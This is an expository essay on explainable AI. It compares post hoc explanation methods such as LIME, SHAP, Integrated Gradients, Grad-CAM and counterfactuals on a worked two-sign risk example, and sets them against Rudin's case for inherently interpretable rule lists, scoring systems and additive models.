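# Opening the Black Box of AI: The Main Approaches and Whether Any Method of Transparency Is Universal

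## What a black box is and what a universal method would have to do

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see without understanding how it gets from one to the other. A program that scores loan applications can be a black box, as can a program that marks suspicious patches on a medical scan or the large language model behind a chatbot. The field that tries to make such systems understandable is called explainable AI (XAI).

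Much of the pressure to open the box comes from outside computer science. Poon and Sung (2021) argued in *Opening the black box of AI‐Medicine* that doctors are slow to adopt AI tools that read scans or suggest diagnoses because they do not trust what they do not fully understand, and that patients who accept human error will probably tolerate little of it from a machine. Poon and Sung asked developers to make the algorithms more interpretable, in small steps, and to show that the tools improve clinical outcomes. In a 2020 book chapter on AI and transparency, the lawyer Thomas Wischmeyer asked how legislators could turn the general call for transparency into workable rules. Wischmeyer thought this less difficult than people often assume, since the law has long experience with human decision-makers, who are also partly opaque. Wischmeyer therefore looked first to legal instruments that already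 work on people.

### Why having the numbers is not enough

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations built from many simple ones. The basic unit, called a neuron by loose analogy with the brain, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Suppose a neuron in a toy lending model receives an applicant's income and debt in thousands of dollars, with a weight of 1 on income and −2 on debt. If the income is 50 and the debt is 20, it passes on 10. If the debt rises to 30, the sum is −10 and it passes on zero. It is easy to see that this neuron is active only when income is more than twice the debt.

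A working network stacks such units in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network that processes images, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. These detectors are not written by anyone but result from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on example data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

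Programmers write each line of conventional software for a reason, and another programmer can usually work out what it was. A weight in a neural network has its value because that value, in combination with all the others, reduced the error on the training data, so there may be no short explanation of what that particular weight is for.

Size makes a network harder to understand. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the full weights of a large language model for anyone to download. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and other learned numbers) in 93 layers, of which about 104 billion take part in processing any given piece of text. Someone reading one parameter a second would need almost 89,000 years to read them all, and would probably learn little about how the model works. The neuron in the toy lending model is easy to describe because its two inputs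 have names. Deep inside a real network, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of thousands of other neurons, most of which have no names either. Networks also spread information across many neurons, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Three kinds of opacity, and opacity to whom

A network with public weights is still opaque, but many systems are opaque for simpler reasons. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. A lender, for example, may refuse to publish a simple scoring formula for fear that competitors will copy it. The second is a lack of technical expertise. An applicant who obtains the lender's code but can't read code learns nothing from it. The third is the scale and form of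 machine-learning computations themselves. Kimi K3 is a clear example of the third, because its weights are public and even experts can't understand its computations.

Technical methods of explanation address the opacity that comes from a system's scale and form. They can also help with lack of expertise by turning a calculation into a picture or sentence that a layperson can follow. They do little against secrecy. An outsider may learn a good deal by questioning a hidden system, but finding out what data the developer trained it on requires a disclosure rule or an owner who decides to share that information.

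For this reason Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, treat explainable AI as only one part of transparency. Their wider list includes trade secrets, the public's general knowledge of data and algorithms, the murky trade in personal data, and the danger that people will game a system once they can see how it works. They also mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven things to address, of which only one is algorithms and the others are data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

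Opacity also depends on who is looking. The most frequently cited definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, and Greif examines it in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. For Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that matter for knowing what one needs to know about it. It is essentially opaque to them if a being of their kind could never know all of those elements. The definition depends heavily on what counts as relevant, which can vary from person to person. A patient may need to know whether the program took account of an earlier operation, while an engineer may need to know why it fails on scans from one make of machine. Greif points out that in many cases there is no universal standard for what counts as relevant. If that is right, any claim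 to have opened the black box needs to specify for whom.

Greif points out another ambiguity. Some authors who call a model opaque mean that they cannot follow how it operates, while others mean that they do not know what its internal quantities represent in the world. A researcher might follow every step by which a network computes a cancer risk from a tissue image and still not know what in the tissue the computed quantity corresponds to. Poon and Sung seem to want this second kind of knowledge when they call for "biological explanation", and a perfect account of the arithmetic would not supply it.

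### Transparency, explanation, interpretability

Authors use the central terms of this field inconsistently. From here on, transparency means that a given person can learn what they need to know about how a system works or how someone used it. An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a system produced an output or how it behaves in general. A hospital that publishes the error rates of its diagnostic software, the origin of the training data and the name of the person responsible provides some transparency, even if it doesn't explain any individual diagnosis. An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, as with the toy lending neuron.

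"Interpretability" is harder to define. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature on how it relates to explainability. Some researchers put interpretability first and hold that a model whose workings are plain can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. A third group uses the two terms interchangeably. Practitioners also disagree, and in the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants thought the terms interchangeable and the others did not.

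Two surveys from the same year use "interpretable" very differently. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), interpretable AI means a "glass-box" model that developers and subject experts can understand directly. Barez and colleagues use the word for research into what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, and the models they study are far from glass boxes. The meaning of "transparency" also varies. Some authors apply it to a model that a person can read, whereas *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats it as a property of a whole system and the way an institution governs it. Access to every weight of a neural network also makes it transparent in one ordinary sense, but Speith (2022) remarks in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that such a network is most likely "not remotely understandable".

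*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues more sharply that loose terms let defenders of the field change their position when criticized. The charge is partisan but plausible. For example, a critic might show that a method misdescribes the model, and a defender might reply that the method was only ever meant to help users.

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that the following distinctions were their main common ground. A local explanation concerns one output ("why did the bank refuse this application?"), while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs ("how does the bank's model treat debt?"). The difference matters even for models that people can read. Anyone can trace a single case through a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, but a very large tree may be too much to take in as a whole. Another distinction is between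 models that people can understand as built and post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for a model after its training. Some post hoc procedures are model-agnostic, meaning that they need only a model's inputs and outputs and so apply to any kind of model. Others use the structure of one particular kind.

Beyond this, the taxonomies differ. Some group methods by how they extract information from a model, and Speith thinks these suit people who want to invent new methods. Others group them by what they produce, such as a ranking of input features (the items of data given to the model) or an informative example from the training data, which is more useful to someone choosing a method for a product. Others describe each method along separate dimensions, such as whether it is local or global, and one of these has more than 30 dimensions. Mixed taxonomies combine all these approaches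 and give newcomers a broad picture, although Speith warns that their categories look mutually exclusive but are not.

As a result, the same method can appear under several categories. LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour around a single case, appears in different taxonomies as a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification and a measure of feature importance. All three labels are fair, since LIME uses the simple model to show which features matter. Other disagreements are real. For example, two taxonomies both separate methods that perturb the input from methods that use a network's structure, but they place two common techniques, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on opposite sides of that line. Speith attributes most of the variety to the taxonomies' different purposes and to the field's youth and rapid growth, which seems right. This means that even a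 taxonomy of the methods has to be designed for a particular reader.

Zhong tries to address this problem with a common framework that describes any explanation by the steps that produced it: interpreting the data, the model and the output, then an optional post hoc analysis, then combining the results into an account for a recipient. Zhong fits very different families of methods into the framework, but it is a common notation for explanations, not a universal method of explaining. Zhong acknowledges that describing an explanation this way does not establish that it is faithful to the model or that its recipient understood it.

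### Four demands on a universal method

A "universal" method of transparency could mean any of four things. The method might have to work for every model, from a two-variable formula to a network with trillions of weights, including designs not yet invented. It might have to serve every audience and purpose. It might have to be completely faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Or researchers, professions and regulators might have to accept it as the standard.

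Working with any model, being faithful to its computation and being understandable to people are separate requirements, and they can conflict. A printout of every weight in a network and every multiplication it performed on a given input would be a completely faithful record of the computation. An engineer could produce one for any neural network, but it would be useless to nearly everybody. A lender's program could instead attach the sentence "your debt was too high" to every refusal. That would work with any model, and every applicant could understand it, but in many cases it would be false.

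The demand that a method serve every audience is probably stricter than it looks. Speith reports that Markus Langer and colleagues suggest people affected by a decision will mostly want a local explanation, to find out whether the system treated them unfairly, while regulators drafting legislation will care less about single cases than about curbing discrimination in general. Developers may prefer methods that use the internals of their particular model. The philosopher Carlos Zednik likewise treats opacity as dependent on a stakeholder's knowledge and aims. A method could meet the demand only if the same output, or a set of outputs from the same procedure, answered the questions of all these people.

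Complete faithfulness is also hard to achieve, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current techniques for explaining a model's inner workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Whether the omissions matter depends on how the explanation is used. One that correctly identifies the main factor in a refusal may be enough for the applicant but fall far short of what an investigator needs to find a hidden fault.

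A method becomes an accepted standard when people and institutions adopt it, whether or not it meets the other three demands. A regulator could make a poor method compulsory, and a good one could go unused because hospitals or courts never agreed on it. Researchers are also some way from agreement. Barez and colleagues describe the scope and standards of interpretability research as still evolving, and cite recent calls for its claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. The following sections test each approach against each of the four demands separately, because meeting one is poor evidence of meeting the rest.

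## Explaining a trained model from the outside

The practical case for post hoc explanation is strong because it does not require replacing the model. A hospital with an accurate but opaque diagnostic model can add a program that runs the model on altered versions of a patient's data, records how the output changes, and presents the results as a list of important features, a coloured picture or a sentence.

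One advantage of post hoc explanation is that it leaves the model unchanged, so its users give up no accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that large datasets have increased the benefits of using complex ones. If an opaque model finds more tumours than a readable one, a hospital that uses only readable models will miss tumours it could have found. Researchers disagree about how often such a gap exists, as the next section explains, but post hoc explanation avoids the risk.

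Model-agnostic methods also let a model's owner keep its internals confidential, as Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues point out in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024). An auditor could study a lender's system through the same interface the lender's staff use. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin noted that such methods would work on future classifiers too, and that a developer choosing between two very different models could compare explanations of the same form. Of the four demands on a universal method, this approach comes closest to meeting the one that it work for every model.

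An invented example shows what the main methods compute. A model estimates a patient's risk of a disease from two signs, A and B. It gives a risk of 0.10 with neither sign, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The task is to explain the estimate for a patient who has both signs. Because the model has only four possible inputs, anyone who can run it can learn everything about its behaviour. Even so, the question of how much sign A contributed has several right answers.

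### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may behave simply on inputs close to a single case, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres.

LIME first describes the case in parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph, even if the model itself works with something less readable. It then switches off random selections of these parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on each altered version. Versions close to the original count for more. If D is the distance between the original x and an altered version z, the weight of z is

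π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where the user sets the width σ. Finally, LIME looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of the parts, that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's output, the weights in g are the explanation, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to forbid any explanation with more than a fixed number of words or patches.

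In the two-sign example, suppose that σ is so small that only the patient's own case and the two versions with one sign removed matter. A linear model can match these three points exactly, with a weight of 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. Each weight is the amount by which the risk falls if the patient loses that sign and keeps the other. The same model gives a person with neither sign a risk of −0.40, which is impossible, but that person lies outside the neighbourhood.

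If all four combinations count equally, the best fit gives 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B. These are the average effects of each sign, taken over cases where the other is present and cases where it is absent. The fit is now a tolerable approximation for all four combinations but exact for none, and it gives our patient a risk of 0.775 instead of 0.90. Between these extremes, if the weight halves with each sign removed, the effects are about 0.53 and 0.43. The right width can't be determined from the data because it depends on how far from the patient the reader wants the explanation to hold.

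Ribeiro and colleagues had some good early results with LIME. One of their classifiers told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheist class. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had planted this fault, and some students may have grown suspicious just from answering the same questions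 twice. Still, accuracy figures alone would probably not have revealed the problem in either classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues described ways their method can fail. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. If the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it well. The sampling is also random, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for governing explanations in working systems, treats this problem as built into the method.

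### Sharing out the credit

A second family of methods borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how people who have earned a sum together might divide it fairly when each is worth more in some combinations than in others. To explain a model, one treats the input features as the people and the change in the output as the sum. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

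The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. There are n features in total, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added one at a time.

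Two signs can be added in two orders. If A is added first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. If A is added after B, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.90, a change of 0.70. The average is 0.45. For B the changes are 0.10 and 0.60, and the average is 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.80, the difference between this patient's risk and that of a person with neither sign. The earlier answers of 0.70 and 0.60 add up to 1.30, so they can't be shares of that difference. Of this patient's risk, 0.50 appears only when both signs are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it evenly between them.

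Lundberg and Lee brought this idea into wide use under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explained an output as a starting value plus one contribution per feature. They set out three properties these contributions should have. The starting value and the contributions should add up to the output. A feature missing from the case should get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution should not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties.

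They also found that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if the weights are chosen differently. In this version, called Kernel SHAP, a combination with k of the M features present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or none are, so the fit must be exact at both ends. With four features, a combination of two gets half the weight of a combination of one or three. The calculation therefore concentrates on very small and very large combinations, where, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, the effect of a single feature is easiest to see. In the two-sign example Kernel SHAP gives 0.45 and 0.35, the same as the equal-weight fit. That agreement is a peculiarity of having only two features, and with three or more the two calculations generally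 differ.

Exact SHAP values are hard to compute because the number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature. A model with 30 features has more than a billion combinations, so Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of them. A variant called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees, but it relies on the structure of the trees, so it is not model-agnostic.

Users also have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models can't accept a blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results, which changes the baseline. Suppose half of all patients have sign A and half have sign B, independently of each other. The average risk is then 0.375, and our patient's Shapley values are about 0.29 for A and 0.24 for B. These values explain why this patient's risk is above average, whereas 0.45 and 0.35 explain why it is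 above that of somebody with neither sign. In practice, most versions of SHAP also assume that features vary independently. If A and B nearly always occur together, much of the calculation then relies on predictions for patients with only one of the signs, who are very rare.

### Gradients and heat maps

For images, researchers had already developed quicker methods. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering one part of a picture at a time and seeing how the classifier's output changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a saliency map, or heat map, based on gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes very slightly, so the map is brightest where a small change would affect the output most. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients, and can do so for every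 pixel at once. Gradient methods require access to the network's internals, whereas LIME, Kernel SHAP and covering up parts of a picture need only inputs and outputs.

To apply a gradient to the two-sign example, let each sign vary continuously from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). One formula that fits all four known values is

risk = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.50ab

For the patient with both signs, the gradient is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. Each gradient matches the effect of removing that sign alone, because the formula is linear in each sign when the other is held fixed.

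Real networks are often not so well behaved. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, even though it is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It collects the gradients along the way:

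(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In effect, the program fades the picture in from black, averages each pixel's gradient over all the steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact answer. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

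In the two-sign formula, the gradient for A rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.70 along the path and averages 0.45, while the gradient for B averages 0.35. These averages match the Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, since it was the smaller number throughout, while the Shapley calculation gives each number half. They admitted that preferring either result was "somewhat subjective", but they argued from axioms that the straight line was the natural path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new versions of that argument after other researchers had found counterexamples.

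The baseline can have odd effects here too. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the picture does not change, so its contribution is always zero, even if a dark spot determined the diagnosis.

Still, Integrated Gradients has exposed mistakes in networks. In one that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical contributions although they had different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. Another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, used the word "charles" as a cue for yes-or-no questions.

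The best-known heat map in medicine is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It works on convolutional networks, which pass many small pattern detectors over an image. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears. The method, described in *Grad-CAM* (2016), takes the gradients of an output, such as the score for "dog", with respect to these grids. It averages the gradients over each grid to get a weight, adds the weighted grids together, keeps only the positive values and lays the result over the image. The map is blurry because the grids are coarse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, points out that Grad-CAM also depends on gradients at a single point, so it can have the same problem with flat regions that led Sundararajan and colleagues to integrate gradients. A variant called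 Score-CAM avoids gradients by masking the image with each grid and measuring the effect on the output.

### The smallest change that alters the output

Someone refused a loan may not care how much each feature contributed to the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling applicants what would have had to be different for them to be approved. In its example, the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. The paper is mainly about what the law could require of companies that make automated decisions, but its proposal is also a technique for explaining a model from the outside.

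Given an input x and a desired output y′, the program looks for a new input x′ that minimizes

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving far from the original. The program gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This measure tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easy to put into a sentence.

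The changes found depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the recommended distance, it left the grade averages unchanged and produced statements such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For both Black students in the sample, the changes included changing their race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A result that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the predictions are independent of race, because it describes only one of the many ways to change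 the output.

Suppose the hospital in the two-sign example treats any risk above 0.5 as high. The patient's risk would be 0.20 without sign A and 0.30 without sign B. Removing either sign reverses the decision, so there are two equally short counterfactual explanations, and they don't rank one sign above the other.

These statements describe the model, not the disease. If sign A is a fever, a drug that lowers the patient's temperature will lower the score but may do nothing for the illness. Wachter and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately because they did not want to require companies to build an accurate causal model, which they thought would be extremely difficult, before explaining anything.

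Images cause a further problem because a change too small to see can make a classifier assign a picture to a completely different class. Such a change is formally a counterfactual, but it explains nothing to the person looking at the picture. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the altered input must be possible as well as close to the original.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) reviews other requirements that later researchers have added. People can't change their height or age, so a useful explanation should suggest changes they can make. Offering several routes to the desired outcome may help. The altered case should also look like a real member of the group that gets that outcome, which usually means changing the original more than the minimum needed to get it. Altmeyer argues that faithfulness to the model should come before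 these requirements, since one can construct realistic-looking counterfactuals even for a badly trained model and so create unwarranted trust in it.

### One patient, several correct answers

The answers in the table below are all correct, and all follow from the same four risks. The last row uses another type of explanation, the if-then rule, which a method called Anchors produces. Such a rule lists features that are enough to produce the output, whatever the other features are.

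| Question about the patient with both signs | Method | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far would the risk fall without this sign alone? | LIME with a narrow neighbourhood; gradient | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| What is the sign's average effect over all four combinations? | Linear fit with equal weights | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| What is its share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.90? | Shapley values; Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.35 |
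| What is its share of the rise above the average patient? | SHAP with other patients as the baseline | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Would removing it reverse the decision? | Counterfactual explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Is it enough on its own for a high-risk decision? | If-then rule | No | No |

One kind of explanation can't replace another. In a second model, suppose the signs act independently, so that the risk is 0.10 with neither, 0.55 with A alone, 0.45 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The Shapley values are again 0.45 and 0.35. But in this model removing B leaves the risk at 0.55, still above the threshold, and only removing A reverses the decision. A patient given only the Shapley values can't tell which of the two models produced them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation of their own method, which doesn't explain the interactions between features.

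This makes it hard for any one of these methods to serve every audience. A doctor who suspects that a colleague recorded sign A by mistake needs to know how far the risk would fall without it. An official checking whether the model relies too heavily on A across thousands of patients needs averages. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, also recommends different methods for different questions. It suggests a heat map to show which parts of an image influence the model, LIME to identify the features behind a single prediction, SHAP values aggregated over many patients to identify the features that matter across a group, and counterfactuals to show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. A hospital could run all of these on the same model, but it would still be using several specialized methods rather than a universal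 one.

The answers in the table are exact only because someone can try all four inputs. For an image with thousands of pixels, LIME and SHAP have to estimate from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed from the start only for an explanation that is faithful to the model near the case in question.

### Where these methods are in use

SHAP has come closest to being a standard. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) already described it as an industry standard that data scientists often defaulted to because they did not know the alternatives or struggled to tell them apart. Altmeyer attributes its popularity to its roots in game theory and the availability of free software. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals among the methods common in practice, along with two that describe a model's overall behaviour. Partial dependence plots show how predictions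 change as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much each feature adds to the model's overall accuracy.

The choice of method depends largely on the type of data. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports that SHAP is the most widely used method in research on Alzheimer's disease. Researchers there apply SHAP and LIME mainly to tables of clinical measurements, and Grad-CAM to brain scans. In radiology, where nearly all the data are images, heat maps are the most common type of explanation. According to the review for radiologists, post hoc methods dominate in the clinic because many of the tools already in use there are black boxes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists a wider range of methods for tissue images, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP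 and covering up parts of the image. Finance relies more on tables, time series and text, and according to *TRACE*, Grad-CAM applies to none of these.

These are mostly reviewers' summaries of research, and it is less clear how often doctors or loan officers see such explanations at work. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) reports that people mostly use post hoc methods offline, to analyse a model outside the situations in which it operates. The computation required may be part of the reason. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared methods at standard settings, using 5,000 altered samples for each LIME explanation and 50 steps for each run of Integrated Gradients.

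Language models make this harder. A prompt can contain thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are far too many combinations to test, and each trial requires running a very large model. The output is text rather than a single risk score, so someone must first choose a number to track, such as the probability of a particular answer. A prompt with half its words missing may also be unlike anything a user would write.

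Researchers have responded mainly by changing what counts as a feature. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) describes two earlier adaptations. TokenSHAP estimates a contribution for each token of the prompt, and SyntaxSHAP does so for larger grammatical units. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models that read financial text, names the amount of computation required as a notable limitation and suggests grouping features hierarchically. For models that answer questions about pictures, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* divides the credit for an answer between the tokens of the question and the pieces of the image to measure how much the model relies on the question's wording instead of the picture. *SkillShapley* (2026) assigns values to the steps of a skill that a language-model agent carries out.

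Other adaptations require access to the model's internals. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines methods that trace an answer back to parts of the documents supplied with a question. One of these, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal state at each word of the answer with its internal states at the words of the documents. A company that holds the model's weights can do this, but a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot can't.

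## Building models that people can read directly

Post hoc methods leave the opaque model in place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that when the stakes are high, as in bail, parole or medicine, developers should replace it with a model whose own calculation is the explanation. The explanation is then completely faithful to the model. But this approach doesn't work for every model, because a readable replacement doesn't explain the opaque model that a court or hospital already uses.

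### The case against a second model

One way to explain a complicated model is to build a simple model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, a court could use the simple model instead of the complicated one. Any imperfect imitation misdescribes some cases, and people who read its explanations can't tell which. One that matches 90% of the complicated model's outputs is wrong about one person in ten.

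Even a model that accurately imitates another model's outputs may rely on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, with race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model could mimic COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS never did. Outsiders can't check the formula directly because it is a trade secret.

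The argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which build a substitute model. A Shapley value or a counterfactual describes one narrower aspect of the black box without replacing it, and that description can be exactly right, as the example with two signs showed. Rudin would accept many of these results if they were called something more modest, such as "summary statistics" of the predictions, but still thinks they leave out too much. For example, the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in one photograph of a husky looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

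Rudin also objected to COMPAS on practical grounds. It does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could read the formula would know to allow for that separately. It also needs more than 130 items of information per person. If clerks mistype 1% of these items and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

### Rules and points

Rudin compared COMPAS with a short list of rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both correct and mistaken predictions.

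It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from the data. CORELS searches for the list that minimizes

(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to exclude most of them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

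A decision tree uses the same kind of logic with more branching. It might first check whether someone has more than three priors, and check age only if the answer is no. Wischmeyer reports that the police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia built their predictive policing system with decision trees instead of neural networks.

Scoring systems replace the questions with points. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for an age of 18 to 24 at release and a point for two or more prior arrests, subtracts a point for an age of 40 or over, and has two further one-point items about earlier arrests. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9%. A 22-year-old with none scores 1, which means 50%. The percentages follow the formula

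risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Doctors have long made scores like this by hand. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding items before using RiskSLIM, which chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 and penalizes every item it includes.

### Curves, prototypes and concepts

Points are a crude way to treat a quantity such as blood pressure. A generalized additive model gives each input feature its own curve and adds up the results. The formula, as Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give it, is

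F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A risk score might start at 5 and add points from one curve for age and another for blood pressure. The age curve is flat until 50 and reaches 6 at age 70, and the blood pressure curve reaches 4 at a reading of 160, so a 70-year-old with that reading scores 15. A doctor can look at each curve separately and notice, for example, if the risk falls at an age where it should rise.

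An additive model can exactly reproduce the model in the previous section whose signs acted independently: 0.10, plus 0.45 for sign A, plus 0.35 for sign B, makes 0.90. It can't reproduce the other model, in which sign A alone added 0.20 and sign B alone added 0.10. Adding these to the starting risk of 0.10 gives 0.40, but the true risk with both signs is 0.90. An extended version of the method adds a term for each chosen pair of features, which would supply the missing 0.50 here. But 30 features make 435 pairs, each with its own surface to study, and that is more than anyone will read.

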